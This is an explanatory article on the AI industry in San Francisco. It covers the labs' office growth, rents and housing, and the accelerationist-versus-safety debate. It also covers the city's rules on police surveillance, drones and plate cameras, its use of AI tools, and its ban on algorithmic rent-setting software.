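# Artificial intelligence in San Francisco: the companies, the city's rules and the protests

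## How San Francisco became a centre of the AI industry

San Francisco is a city of about 826,000 people in northern California. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier labs), have their headquarters there, alongside several hundred smaller AI firms. San Francisco is also a county, so one government does the work that separate city and county governments do elsewhere in California. The mayor runs most departments and can veto legislation, while the eleven-member Board of Supervisors passes the city's ordinances. An elected City Attorney, David Chiu since 2021, represents the city and can also bring civil suits in the name of the people of California. Voters also make laws through frequent ballot measures. Under a rule called preemption, neither city officials nor voters can use local law to regulate matters reserved to the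 state or federal government.

### Where the labs settled

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research group. It worked first from a founder's apartment in the Mission District, then for several years from the Pioneer Building, a former trunk factory in the same neighbourhood. In 2023 it subleased two buildings from Uber in Mission Bay, a redeveloped rail yard on the eastern waterfront, and it has kept adding space there since.

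Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Two years later it had 160 people in a 17,000-square-foot building in Jackson Square, according to the property executive Kaufman (2026) in *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk*. It then moved to 500 Howard Street, South of Market, which it first sublet and later leased directly. It has since taken a 13-year lease at 300 Howard and will move in in stages during 2027. Locals call this part of Howard Street Anthropic Row.

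OpenAI and Anthropic both passed a million square feet of office space in the spring of 2026, according to The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high*. OpenAI is now the city's second-largest office tenant, behind Google, and Anthropic is the fourth-largest, according to Hong's *The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded* (2026).

The companies' staff grew at a similar rate. During 2023 Anthropic went from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed for a Nasdaq listing. Kaufman, relying on a trade newsletter's account of the company's filings, puts its headcount at 940 at the end of 2024 and roughly 5,300 by late September 2026. Those figures cover the whole company, and a growing part of its staff works outside San Francisco. In New York, where Anthropic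 had 15,000 square feet, it has leased an entire 16-storey building of 466,000 square feet, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026).

Elon Musk's xAI took over the Pioneer Building after OpenAI left, though it kept its main base in Palo Alto. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, is also in the city, and Google and Meta run much of their AI research within an hour's drive to the south. Other firms in the area sell tools and services built on the labs' models. One of these, LangChain, had 11,800 square feet in South of Market and about a year later sublet 70,000 square feet from Sony two blocks away, according to The Real Deal's *SF’s great AI lease-up continues with latest firm growing nearly sixfold* (2026).

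In earlier technology booms, Google, Apple and Meta grew up in Silicon Valley and later opened San Francisco offices to attract young staff who wanted to live in the city. Neely (2026) observed in *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south* that the current growth is starting in San Francisco and spreading south, with OpenAI among the companies signing large leases in the Valley.

People in the industry usually say that AI companies choose San Francisco for its supply of staff. The city has over 40 percent of all open AI jobs in the United States, according to a job-tracking site's figures cited in Hong, and a researcher who leaves one lab can join or found another without moving house. Funding is also nearby. The brokerage Newmark counted $252 billion of venture funding in the city in the first five months of 2026, compared with $117 billion in all of 2025. Newmark's Mo Spikes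 told the San Francisco Business Times that such funding has long been among the strongest drivers of demand for offices, The Real Deal reported.

AI companies also prefer their staff to work together in person. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that letting everyone work remotely forever had been one of the technology industry's worst mistakes. The pandemic had also left the city with a lot of empty, furnished office space. Newly funded firms wanted offices they could use immediately, and companies from the previous boom were glad to give up theirs. Tenants were offering nearly 10 million square feet for sublease in mid-2023, and by June 2026 that had fallen to about 3.4 million.

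It is hard to tell how much each of these factors mattered. OpenAI's founders set it up where some of them already lived, and part of the cluster may have formed because people stayed where they were.

### Counting the boom

The most quoted figures come from the brokerage JLL, which found 23 AI companies in the city in 2022, occupying less than 1.1 million square feet. By August 2026 it found 413 companies occupying 8.5 million square feet, about a tenth of San Francisco's office stock, as CRE Daily's *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco’s Office Market* (2026) reported. The later total does not yet fully include Anthropic's 420,000 square feet at 300 Howard or OpenAI's 280,000 at Dropbox's former headquarters, because the two companies have not finished moving in. The number of companies is a less reliable measure of growth than the floor space, because software companies had good reason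 to start describing themselves as AI companies after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

About a tenth of the space AI firms leased in San Francisco in 2026 was for research and development, much of it for robotics. Firms seeking such space traditionally looked further south, and Allwork.Space's *AI Companies Now Account For 10% Of San Francisco’s Office Space* (2026) attributes the change to the city's engineers and investors.

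Estimates of the city's office vacancy rate vary by source. For the second quarter of 2026, CRE Daily and Allwork.Space give about 32 percent, without naming who measured it. *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (The Real Deal, 2026) reports 29.7 percent for the same quarter, from the brokerage CBRE. *How SF's AI Boom Could Sideline Downtown Housing* (Brinklow, 2026) reports 28 percent from Colliers, another brokerage. By November, estimates from two data companies, CoStar and Yardi, differed by at least seven percentage points.

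| Measured by | When | Vacancy | Direction | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not named | Q2 2026 | about 32% | not given | CRE Daily |
| CBRE | Q2 2026 | 29.7% | down from 34.7% a year earlier | The Real Deal |
| Colliers | August 2026 | 28% | down from a peak of 31% | Brinklow |
| CoStar | November 2026 | under 20% | down from a peak above 30% | Kaufman |
| Yardi | November 2026 | 26.8% | up 0.6 points in a year | Kaufman |

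Each firm calculates the vacancy rate from its own list of buildings. Yardi leaves out anything under 25,000 square feet. Others use a different cutoff or include owner-occupied buildings, which lower the rate because they are rarely empty. Firms also differ over whether a floor counts as vacant when a tenant has left but still pays rent, and over whether a newly leased floor counts as occupied when the lease is signed or when people move in. If 8.5 million square feet is a tenth of the stock, the total is about 85 million, and the choice between signing and move-in dates changes the rate by half a percentage point for 300 Howard alone.

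Brokers earn commissions on leases and sales, so they gain when tenants and buyers believe that the market has turned, and most press coverage repeats their numbers. Their interest does not explain the spread in the rates, since the lowest rate in the table comes from CoStar, which sells data. It is more likely to affect their forecasts and what they choose to stress. Brinklow wrote in August that all analyses agreed the rate was falling, but Yardi's November figure is an exception and a reason to be slightly cautious about the overall trend.

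AI firms do seem to account for most of the improvement. CBRE credits them with 30 percent of leasing since 2023 and more than three-quarters of net absorption, the change in occupied space. The city government, however, signed the largest lease in nearly a decade, taking another 502,000 square feet at 1455 Market Street in 2026.

The recovery is also very local. *Forget the glass towers. SF's AI boom finds a home* (Neely, 2026) reports that Jackson Square had 18.5 percent vacancy in the spring, with AI start-ups and venture capital firms paying up to $140 a square foot, while over 40 percent of South of Market was vacant. Kaufman similarly interprets the CoStar and Yardi figures as showing that the best buildings on a few blocks have recovered, while dated buildings on less desirable streets have not.

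### Mayors, taxes and rents

San Francisco's politicians badly wanted the city to become a centre of the AI industry. In 2023 people commonly described downtown as being in a "doom loop", in which empty offices cut tax revenue, the city cuts services, and more tenants leave. Mayor London Breed responded by calling San Francisco the "AI capital of the world" in speeches and announcements until she left office. In March 2024 voters also approved her proposal to loosen limits on new office construction, an idea that Brinklow recalls seemed ludicrous at the time.

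Daniel Lurie defeated Breed in November 2024 and continued her efforts to court the industry. He chose Altman as one of the leaders of his transition team before taking office in January 2025, and as mayor he has personally lobbied company executives to stay and expand. His ties to the industry have helped him at least once. When President Trump called off a planned deployment of federal immigration agents to the city in October 2025, he said that Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce were among those who had phoned to urge him to do so.

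The city hopes the industry will bring in tax revenue. San Francisco taxes business receipts, property and property sales, and owners and brokers expect about $5 billion of office sales in 2026. It is less clear how much of the city's revenue comes from AI companies. Their staff numbers are a poor guide, because a 2024 ballot measure shifted the business tax away from payroll and towards sales made in the city. The prospect of commercial revenue also changes what developers build. The new owners of an abandoned excavation on First Street, where a mix of homes and offices was once planned, now intend to build only offices.

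The boom has made housing harder to afford. Over two-thirds of San Franciscans rent, and in *Lurie declares ‘rent emergency’ as S.F. rents spike due to AI boom*, Gilman (2026) attributes a 26 percent rise in the median rent within a year to the industry's growth. The median price of a single-family house reached $2.39 million in October 2026, up 29 percent in a year. In August the property firm Redfin estimated that current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic could hold about $198 billion in shares after tax, equal to nearly a third of the value of all housing in the metropolitan area. That estimate depends on valuations that had not yet been tested on a public market, and many of the shareholders will never buy a house there. However, one recent listing let buyers pay in the two companies' shares.

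Housing in San Francisco is expensive both because new workers have money to spend and because the city for decades allowed little building outside its eastern neighbourhoods. A zoning plan that became law in December 2025 permits denser housing more widely, but homes take years to build and the new employees arrived in months.

On 10 September 2026 Lurie declared a "rent emergency" and proposed six ordinances along with more than $30 million in spending. Maxwell (2026), in *SF Mayor Declares Rent Emergency, Announces Several Tenant Protection Proposals*, lists the main parts:

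- a ban on evicting tenants who owe less than one month's fair-market rent
- a 10 percent cap on "banked" increases, which landlords save up from earlier years and impose together
- a 25 percent rise in relocation payments, about $3,000 per tenant, for people whose landlords leave the rental business
- $3 million for free lawyers in eviction cases, enough to give full help to about 400 more households
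- $27 million in rent subsidies for about 650 very poor households

The last item accounts for most of the money. It replaces federal housing vouchers that the households expect to lose, so it has little to do with AI.

Dean Preston, a former supervisor on the city's left, complained that the plan does little to lower rents. *5 Things Mayor Daniel Lurie Could Do If He Were Actually Serious* sets out his alternatives. He is right about the plan, though its limits are largely due to state laws that override the city's. The Costa-Hawkins Act of 1995 bars California cities from capping the rent a landlord asks of a new tenant, and the Ellis Act of 1985 guarantees landlords the right to evict tenants in order to stop renting. A mayor can still raise compensation for evicted tenants, pay for their lawyers and subsidise cheaper homes, which Preston wants more of.

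The city's economy has come to depend on a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together took more than half of California's venture capital in 2026. Kaufman points out that if their valuations fell, employees who have borrowed against shares to buy houses would lose wealth and collateral at the same time, and landlords would face a glut of subleases like those that followed earlier technology booms. He sees no sign of this yet. Anthropic's listing, which has also drawn protests, will set the first public price for some of that wealth, and OpenAI may follow in 2027.

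This kind of dependence weakens a city's bargaining position. Anthropic was able to add half a million square feet in New York quickly, and its legal home is outside San Francisco. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists it as a Delaware corporation, with a private mailbox on Market Street as its head office address.

### Hacker houses and the quarrel over speed

The AI boom created a social scene in San Francisco before AI companies had leased much office space. In early 2023 young founders began filling "hacker houses", shared homes where people live and write software together, and the area around Hayes Valley, west of City Hall, was nicknamed Cerebral Valley. Some houses offered little more than cheap rooms, while others ran investment programmes that took a stake in the residents' companies. There were hackathons at weekends, and most evenings there was a launch party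 or a talk where people met future employers.

Much of the discussion was about whether AI should be developed so fast. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known advocate, who posted as "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, which funded much of the early research on AI risk. In November 2023 accelerationists filled a San Francisco nightclub for a party called "Keep AI Open", with the musician Grimes as DJ.

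Accelerationists argue that technology is the reason most people are no longer poor, and that intelligence is the most useful technology of all. In their view, every year of delay harms people, including those who die of diseases that better AI would have helped to cure. They consider the disasters that critics describe speculative, whereas history has shown the danger of a few companies or governments controlling a technology. They say safety rules tend to concentrate control in this way because only the largest firms can afford to comply, and that letting many people build AI and publish models openly is a better protection. Some, including Verdon, also argue from physics that life and intelligence spread because they are good at capturing and using energy, so trying to stop them is futile as well as wrong.

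The people they call "doomers" mostly dislike the word, and many of them work in AI. They would say they want the cures too. They worry because developers train these systems rather than design them, and nobody knows how to ensure that a system more capable than its makers will pursue its makers' goals. People learn from accidents with most technologies, but they might not get a second chance with a system that can outmanoeuvre every attempt to correct it. Competition makes this worse, because each lab believes a less careful rival will get there first. They therefore think the burden of proof should fall on the builders, who should wait if they cannot meet it.

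Doomers and accelerators disagree less about how powerful AI will become than about whether a serious mistake could be undone, and whether delay would make anyone safer or only hand control to fewer people. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Many in the city saw the episode as a fight between the two sides.

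### Two diplomatic meetings

The day before his dismissal, Altman had spoken in San Francisco at a summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific economies. A day earlier, on 15 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They met at Filoli, a country estate in Woodside, about 30 miles south of the city, though people often describe the result as a San Francisco agreement.

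American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but the talks produced little. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. No second round followed before Biden left office. He and Xi did agree in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow, but it was the first of its kind between the two countries.

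On 20 and 21 November 2024, the US government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. These institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and study how to test them. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Meeting in San Francisco brought officials together with the companies whose models they hoped to examine. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told them that safety testing should become mandatory.

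The members announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content and presented the results of their first joint test. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had led the test, which covered Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance on tasks in several languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a text it had been given. The main lesson was that small differences in how each institute set up the same test could change the result.

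Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, and governments soon began dropping the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The joint tests continued and moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates.

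## What the city lets its own police and departments use

San Francisco has much more control over its own departments than over the AI companies. In 2019 it became the first US city to ban its agencies from using facial recognition, and it required them to get permission for other surveillance tools. Voters and supervisors have since loosened those rules, especially for the police.

### The 2019 ordinance

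Supervisor Aaron Peskin wrote what its supporters called the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance. The Board passed it 8–1 in May 2019, with two members absent, according to My TechDecisions. The ordinance created Chapter 19B of the Administrative Code, which bars city departments from obtaining, keeping, accessing or using facial recognition or information derived from it (City and County of San Francisco, 2019). The definition covers any automated or partly automated process that helps identify or verify a person from their face.

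The city's face recognition ban does not apply to private companies, residents or federal agencies, and it exempts the federally regulated parts of the airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff can opt out of the chapter of city code that contains the ban for an investigation or prosecution if they certify in writing that they need a particular tool. Police can use footage from a shop's camera, but they cannot ask the shop to run a face search on it. If someone sends police a match they did not request, they do not break the rules as long as they log it in a public report.

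The original wording also banned city phones that unlock by scanning a face. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019) fixed this in December by allowing devices with built-in facial recognition, provided staff cannot remove the feature and do not use it.

For other surveillance tools, such as licence-plate readers or software that forecasts crime, a department goes through five steps:

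1. It writes an impact report on how the tool works, what it costs, how it could affect civil liberties and what happened when other governments used it.
2. The Committee on Information Technology (COIT), which sets technology rules for city departments, drafts a policy on permitted uses, access to the data, storage and sharing. Since January 2025 the department has drafted this itself.
3. COIT holds a public hearing and recommends that the Board adopt, change or reject the policy.
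4. The department publishes the report and the policy at least 30 days before the Board first considers them.
5. The Board votes on the policy as an ordinance. It is supposed to approve only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the policy protects civil rights and no group suffers a disparate impact.

A department must do all this before it seeks money for a tool, accepts one as a gift, puts one to a new use or arranges to regularly receive someone else's surveillance data. Departments could keep using tools they already had in 2019 until the Board acted on them. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, a department can use a tool without approval for up to seven days, but it must report to the Board within 60 days. The San Francisco Police Department lists several such reports, including one on the unrest of May 2020 and others on joint operations that used drones.

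Departments originally had to file a yearly report on each approved tool, covering complaints, costs, effectiveness and data sharing. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) also required the Controller, the city's chief financial officer and auditor, to check each year whether departments were following their policies.

Anyone affected by a violation can sue the city after giving it written notice and 30 days to correct the problem. A court can order the city to comply and to pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees, but the chapter does not provide for damages. Three activists sued in 2020 after police watched the George Floyd protests through a downtown business district's cameras. A judge ruled for the city in 2022 because police had briefly used the same network before the law took effect. Later that year the Board approved a policy that let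 police watch private cameras live.

The ban has been hard to enforce. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches since 2019, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman acknowledged that the requests broke the ordinance, but the department faced no penalty.

### The argument over the ban

The supervisors wrote into the ordinance that facial recognition's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" and that it would worsen racial injustice. Researchers had found in 2018 that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. More accurate software would address that problem but worsen another that the coalition behind the law had raised. In the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves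 Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, the coalition argued that governments could use the technology to track people going about their daily lives, discourage them from political activity and expose immigrants to deportation.

Opponents of the ban said police could use the technology to find suspects, missing children and people with dementia. Joel Engardio, then of the residents' group Stop Crime SF and later a supervisor, agreed that it was not good enough to use in 2019 but asked why the city should rule out a better version. A temporary moratorium would have met his objection, though in practice it differs little from a ban, since the Board can repeal an ordinance whenever it has the votes. Mayor Breed objected to the approval process as well as the ban and said the law had "hobbled law enforcement".

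### Armed robots

A state law led to the Board's best-known vote on police technology. Assembly Bill 481, which took effect in 2022, requires local elected officials to approve a policy for any military equipment their police use, which the law defines to include robots and drones. San Francisco's police had a dozen working robots, mostly for bomb disposal and inspecting dangerous places. Their draft policy allowed them to use a robot to kill if lives were in imminent danger and no other option was better. They had no plans to fit the robots with guns, but they could attach explosives, as Dallas police had done in 2016 to kill a gunman.

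On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors voted eight to three to let police use robots for lethal force, after amending the policy so that only a few senior officers could authorise it. Supporters wanted the option for a mass shooting in which officers could not safely approach. Opponents feared that police would find it easier to kill from a distance, and protests followed. A week later the Board barred lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to committee.

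### Proposition E

In March 2024 voters approved Breed's Proposition E by 54.09 percent to 45.91, according to the certified count in Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*. The measure exempted much police technology from Chapter 19B and loosened the rules on car chases and paperwork.

| Tool | Who approves it before use | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Police drones | The Board, under state law | The Board reviews their use each year |
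| Police street cameras | The police chief, after a neighbourhood meeting | Police report to the Board each year |
| Other new police surveillance tools | Nobody outside the department | Police submit a policy within a year and keep the tool unless the Board disapproves it |
| Other departments' surveillance tools | The Board, after a COIT hearing | The department reports after a year, then every two years |

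The measure bars police from using the technology to infringe on protest or other First Amendment rights. They must delete public footage after 30 days. Only a captain or someone more senior can authorise staff to view the footage or keep it longer, and only for an open criminal investigation.

People disagreed about whether Proposition E also lifted the facial-recognition ban. According to the official ballot digest, police could use drones and cameras "including those with facial recognition technology", as Mission Local reported before the election. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said the ban would survive. The ACLU opposed the measure and, relying on the City Attorney's view, warned voters about "face-scanning drones".

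The City Attorney has the stronger argument on drones. Two weeks after the vote, Cabrera (2024), in *Implementation of Proposition E*, a memo from the City Attorney's office, advised that the ban does not apply when police use drones in vehicle pursuits. The San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E* (2024) exempts police drones from the requirements of Chapter 19B, including the ban. It also puts the exemption in a new Chapter 96I, which takes priority over conflicting ordinances. That priority matters because the ban begins "Notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter", which might otherwise let it override an exemption in the same chapter.

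The EFF's reading is more plausible for street cameras, because Chapter 96I does not cover them. The ban still stands for the rest of police work, and the department describes it as current law on its website. The website's inventory lists no product as a facial-recognition tool, but it also omits drones.

The Board could soon undo some of this. Until 1 January 2027 it needs eight votes to amend Chapter 96I, and after that a simple majority is enough. Chapter 19B exempts drones only while Chapter 96I does, so six supervisors and a willing mayor could then bring drones back under the 2019 rules, including the ban. Cabrera advised that the Board cannot amend the one-year trial of other new tools.

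Peskin sponsored the next change, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (Ordinance 284-24), which passed 10–0 in December 2024. Departments that use surveillance tools now draft the policies for them, and must report every two years after their first report. They no longer have to report a tool's annual cost or how often they share its data. But every six months COIT must publish the number of tools still waiting for an approved policy, including those the police are using under Proposition E.

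There was a practical case for the change because COIT had fallen far behind on drafting policies. The change also lets the office with the most to gain from a permissive policy write the first version. The public hearing and the Board's vote remain as checks, but the Board now votes on most new police tools after police have started using them.

### Drones

San Francisco's police bought six drones for $35,000 in May 2024, which gave them air support for the first time in 24 years, according to KQED's *San Francisco Police Deploy Drone Surveillance After 24 Year Break*. The flight logs on the San Francisco Police Department's *Drones* page begin on 16 May. State law requires approval before use, but the Board of Supervisors didn't approve a drone policy until September, by nine votes to two, according to its *Use of Unassisted Aerial Vehicles* (2024). The city's bar association was among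 the groups that objected to the police using drones before approval, San Francisco Attorney Magazine reported.

Private money paid for much of the expansion. In June 2025 the city accepted a $9.4 million donation for more drones and ten new takeoff sites, according to Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025). Chris Larsen, chairman of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, was behind the gift. As part of it, the police Real-Time Investigation Center, where staff watch camera feeds and fly the drones, moved into offices that Ripple had leased. Larsen had also been a major donor to the Proposition E campaign.

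Police flew dozens of drone surveillance missions a month in mid-2024, more than 100 a month by spring 2025 and over 600 in February 2026, Melendez and Myers (2026) report in *A look at SFPD's new drone program*. The drones flew mostly over the Mission, South of Market and the Tenderloin, most often because of a stolen vehicle. On one flight the reporters watched, an operator followed a stolen minivan until the driver parked, and plainclothes officers then moved in. Following a stolen vehicle by drone can be much safer than a car chase. In June, Hopkins (2026) reported in *New eyes in SoMa skies* on plans for an autumn pilot program in South of Market that would send drones as first responders to calls.

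Proposition E authorises police to use drones in vehicle pursuits and active criminal investigations. The San Francisco Public Defender argued in *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026), a letter to the civilian Police Commission that oversees the department, that police had gone well beyond the uses the Board approved in 2024. Police reported about 1,122 drone deployments in 2025, including patrols, which the approved policy had not listed. The Board unanimously passed a resolution in mid-2026 endorsing "continued use", but the Public Defender argues that state law requires the Board to pass an ordinance before the new use begins.

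The Public Defender objects to drone patrols mainly because police can watch people first and look for a reason to investigate them afterwards. Several other California police departments, including Chula Vista's and Culver City's, fly drones but forbid patrols. The San Francisco Police Department takes its mandate from a different line of Proposition E. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), a February draft of the department's drone order, quotes the duty to use technology "to the maximum extent possible". The same sentence of Proposition E makes that duty subject to the city's privacy policies, so it cannot settle how far patrols should go.

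A later draft would have allowed drones wherever an officer could be deployed. The commission held off on approving it in September (48 Hills, *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash*, 2026). That month, Lipton and Hussain warned in *EFF to San Francisco Police* (2026) that the proposed rules could lead to general surveillance of the whole city.

On 14 October the commission passed an amended drone policy by five votes to one. It bars "general surveillance" and personal use but allows flights for "public safety", according to *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026). Police would need a warrant to look deliberately into a home or an enclosed private yard. This is the clearest new limit, though California's Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that police could not inspect an enclosed backyard from the air without a warrant. "Public safety" could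 cover almost anything police do, so the policy's effect depends largely on how supervisors and commanders interpret the term.

The policy still needs the Board's approval. In *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*, Bultman (2026) described it as still in development in mid-November and found flight records that were vague or missing data. Such gaps would make it hard to tell a patrol from an investigation, whatever the policy's final wording.

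The Council on Information Technology's *Unmanned Aircraft System (Drone Technology) Policy* (2019) sets citywide standards for drone use, which the council amended in June 2026. Bultman (2026) reported in *San Francisco relaxing restrictions on drones* that the proposed changes would loosen the minimum requirements for every department that flies drones.

### Licence plates, leaks and crime

Police began installing about 400 licence-plate cameras from Flock Safety in 2024. The cameras record passing cars, and software reads the plates so that officers can search for a vehicle or get an alert when a stolen one goes by. In 2009, an earlier plate reader misread the plate of Denise Green, an off-duty bus driver, and officers held her at gunpoint without checking the number.

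More recent complaints concern who can see the data. In September 2025 the EFF and the ACLU alleged that San Francisco had given agencies in Georgia, Texas and elsewhere direct access to its license plate database, and that some searches mentioned federal immigration enforcement. In July 2026 WIRED reported that a sharing link had left live police drone video, including footage of detentions, open to anyone for about six months. Police said they cut off the link once they discovered the problem.

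Lurie kept the plate cameras but announced tighter rules on 29 September 2026. Officers will lose access to plate data after 30 days, and they must give a reason and an incident number for each active search, according to KQED's *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions* (2026). These rules make improper searches easier to trace, but an officer could still attach a real incident number to an unrelated search, so someone will have to check the records.

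Lurie credits the cameras with reducing crime. Police say crime fell 25 percent in 2025 and another 20 percent in 2026, partly because of their new tools, according to KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program*. Privacy advocates reply that wider trends may explain more of the drop.

Police can point to individual arrests that a drone or plate camera made possible, and these tools probably help them catch car thieves. Citywide crime totals are much weaker evidence, because crime was also falling across the country and San Francisco introduced drones, plate cameras and looser pursuit rules in the same year. Comparing neighbourhoods would not settle the question either, because police fly drones most where they already expect crime. Introducing the tools in similar districts at different times would have given a better answer.

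### AI in city offices

The city has been less strict about AI for office work. Its first guidelines on generative AI, issued in December 2023, let staff use chatbots for drafting and summarising if they checked the results and disclosed the use. Staff could not enter information the city would not release to the public. A July 2025 revision directed staff to tools the city had vetted and still restricted putting sensitive data into public chatbots.

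That month Lurie made Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model, available to nearly 30,000 city employees under the city's existing Microsoft licence. More than 2,000 staff had tried it for six months, and the city reported savings of up to five hours a week, which gives little idea of how much time a typical nurse or clerk saved.

In 2024 the Board added Chapter 22J to the Administrative Code. It requires a public inventory of the AI tools departments use, with answers to 22 questions about each, and the full inventory was due in January 2026. This is a lighter control than Chapter 19B, since listing a tool does not require the Board's approval. Residents and journalists can still use the inventory to see which tools to ask about.

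AI has also helped the city rewrite its laws. The City Attorney's office worked with a Stanford University lab whose AI tool searched the municipal code for redundant requirements, including reports that departments had to write. This led to a 362-page ordinance, which the Board passed 7–4 in July 2026, according to Mission Local (2026). Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Anthropic's Claude to work out what the ordinance would change. She agreed with the substance but voted no because she thought decisions about dropping reports deserved a fuller process.

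One of the changes reduced audits of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. Supervisor Jackie Fielder argued that frequent audits were crucial to civil liberties. An AI tool can quickly find hundreds of reporting duties, but deciding whether a report is worth the staff time is a political judgement. Given two extra weeks to examine the ordinance, supervisors restored reports on domestic violence and sexual harassment but left the surveillance audit at once every five years.

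## What the city can require of private companies

California's constitution lets cities make their own laws unless state or federal law overrides them. San Francisco used that power in 2024 to ban a kind of pricing software. On other matters, it has had to sue under state law or try to persuade state regulators, who were free to ignore it.

### Rent-setting software

Large landlords often use "revenue management" software to set apartment rents. The biggest supplier is RealPage, a Texas company. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains a settlement with RealPage, describes how its main products worked. They collected applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy figures from the programs landlords use to run their buildings. RealPage trained models on such data to predict how likely people were to apply for an apartment or renew a lease.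 The software then combined those predictions with private data from competing buildings to recommend a rent.

An invented example shows why competitors' data is so useful. A landlord has 100 similar apartments and can ask either $3,200 or $2,900 a month for them. The income depends on what rival landlords do:

| The landlord asks | If rivals ask $3,200 | If rivals cut to $2,900 |
|---|---|---|
| $3,200 | 94 let, $300,800 a month | 80 let, $256,000 a month |
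| $2,900 | 100 let, $290,000 a month | 96 let, $278,400 a month |

A landlord who can see only advertised rents does not know which column applies, so cutting the rent is the safer choice. If a pricing program's data shows that rivals are signing new leases at $3,200 and have few empty apartments, it can recommend $3,200 with confidence. Six apartments stay empty, but the other tenants pay $300 more, so the landlord still makes more money than by cutting the rent. The new leases are then added to the data used for the rivals' next recommendations, so rents can stay high without landlords contacting each other to agree on a price.

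ProPublica's 2022 investigation of RealPage prompted the first tenant lawsuits. RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Better forecasts can lower a rent when demand is weak, but the Justice Department alleged that RealPage had built in "guardrails" that overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents.

The City of San Francisco's *Sec. 37.10C Use and Sale of Algorithmic Devices Prohibited* bans software that performs calculations on competitors' non-public data about rents or occupancy to advise a landlord what to charge or whether to leave a unit vacant. Removing names from the data does not make the software legal. Landlords can still use software that relies on public data, and reports that summarise existing rents without recommending future ones. Supervisor Aaron Peskin proposed the ban, and the Board of Supervisors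 passed it 11–0 in September 2024. San Francisco was the first US city to adopt such a ban, according to Bisnow's *San Francisco Bans 'Price-Fixing' Software For Apartments*.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ban on Automated Rent-Setting* (2024) states that it does not regulate how much rent a landlord may charge. That wording matters because the state's Costa-Hawkins Act limits local rent control. The city could restrict how landlords arrive at a price, but a landlord who reaches the same price with a spreadsheet and public listings breaks no rule.

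Each apartment counts as a separate violation each month, with a civil penalty of up to $1,000. A landlord who used a banned tool on 200 apartments for a year could owe $2.4 million. The City Attorney can sue both landlords and the companies that sell the software. Tenants and nonprofit tenant groups can sue only landlords. The groups gained that right in October 2025.

RealPage called the ordinance "misplaced" and blamed high rents on a shortage of housing. It also told Bisnow that it could configure its software to comply and served only 10 percent of the city's rental market. Peskin's figure was 70 percent, but he counted apartments whose owners or managers used any company's revenue management software. An owner might use such software in some buildings and not others, so neither figure shows how many rents the banned calculations affected.

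RealPage was right that the ban would not make the city affordable. Rents rose sharply while it was in force. They might have risen even faster without the ban, but any effect it had was small compared with that of growing demand.

Enforcement has been slow. A tenant sued Greystar, a large property manager, under the ordinance in the summer of 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026). The law firm's survey of that summer's cases includes a suit by the city of Providence, Rhode Island, but none by San Francisco's City Attorney. A plaintiff must show that a building used the prohibited functions after the ban took effect on 14 October 2024. Proof that the landlord paid for RealPage's software may not be enough, because suppliers were changing their products during that time.

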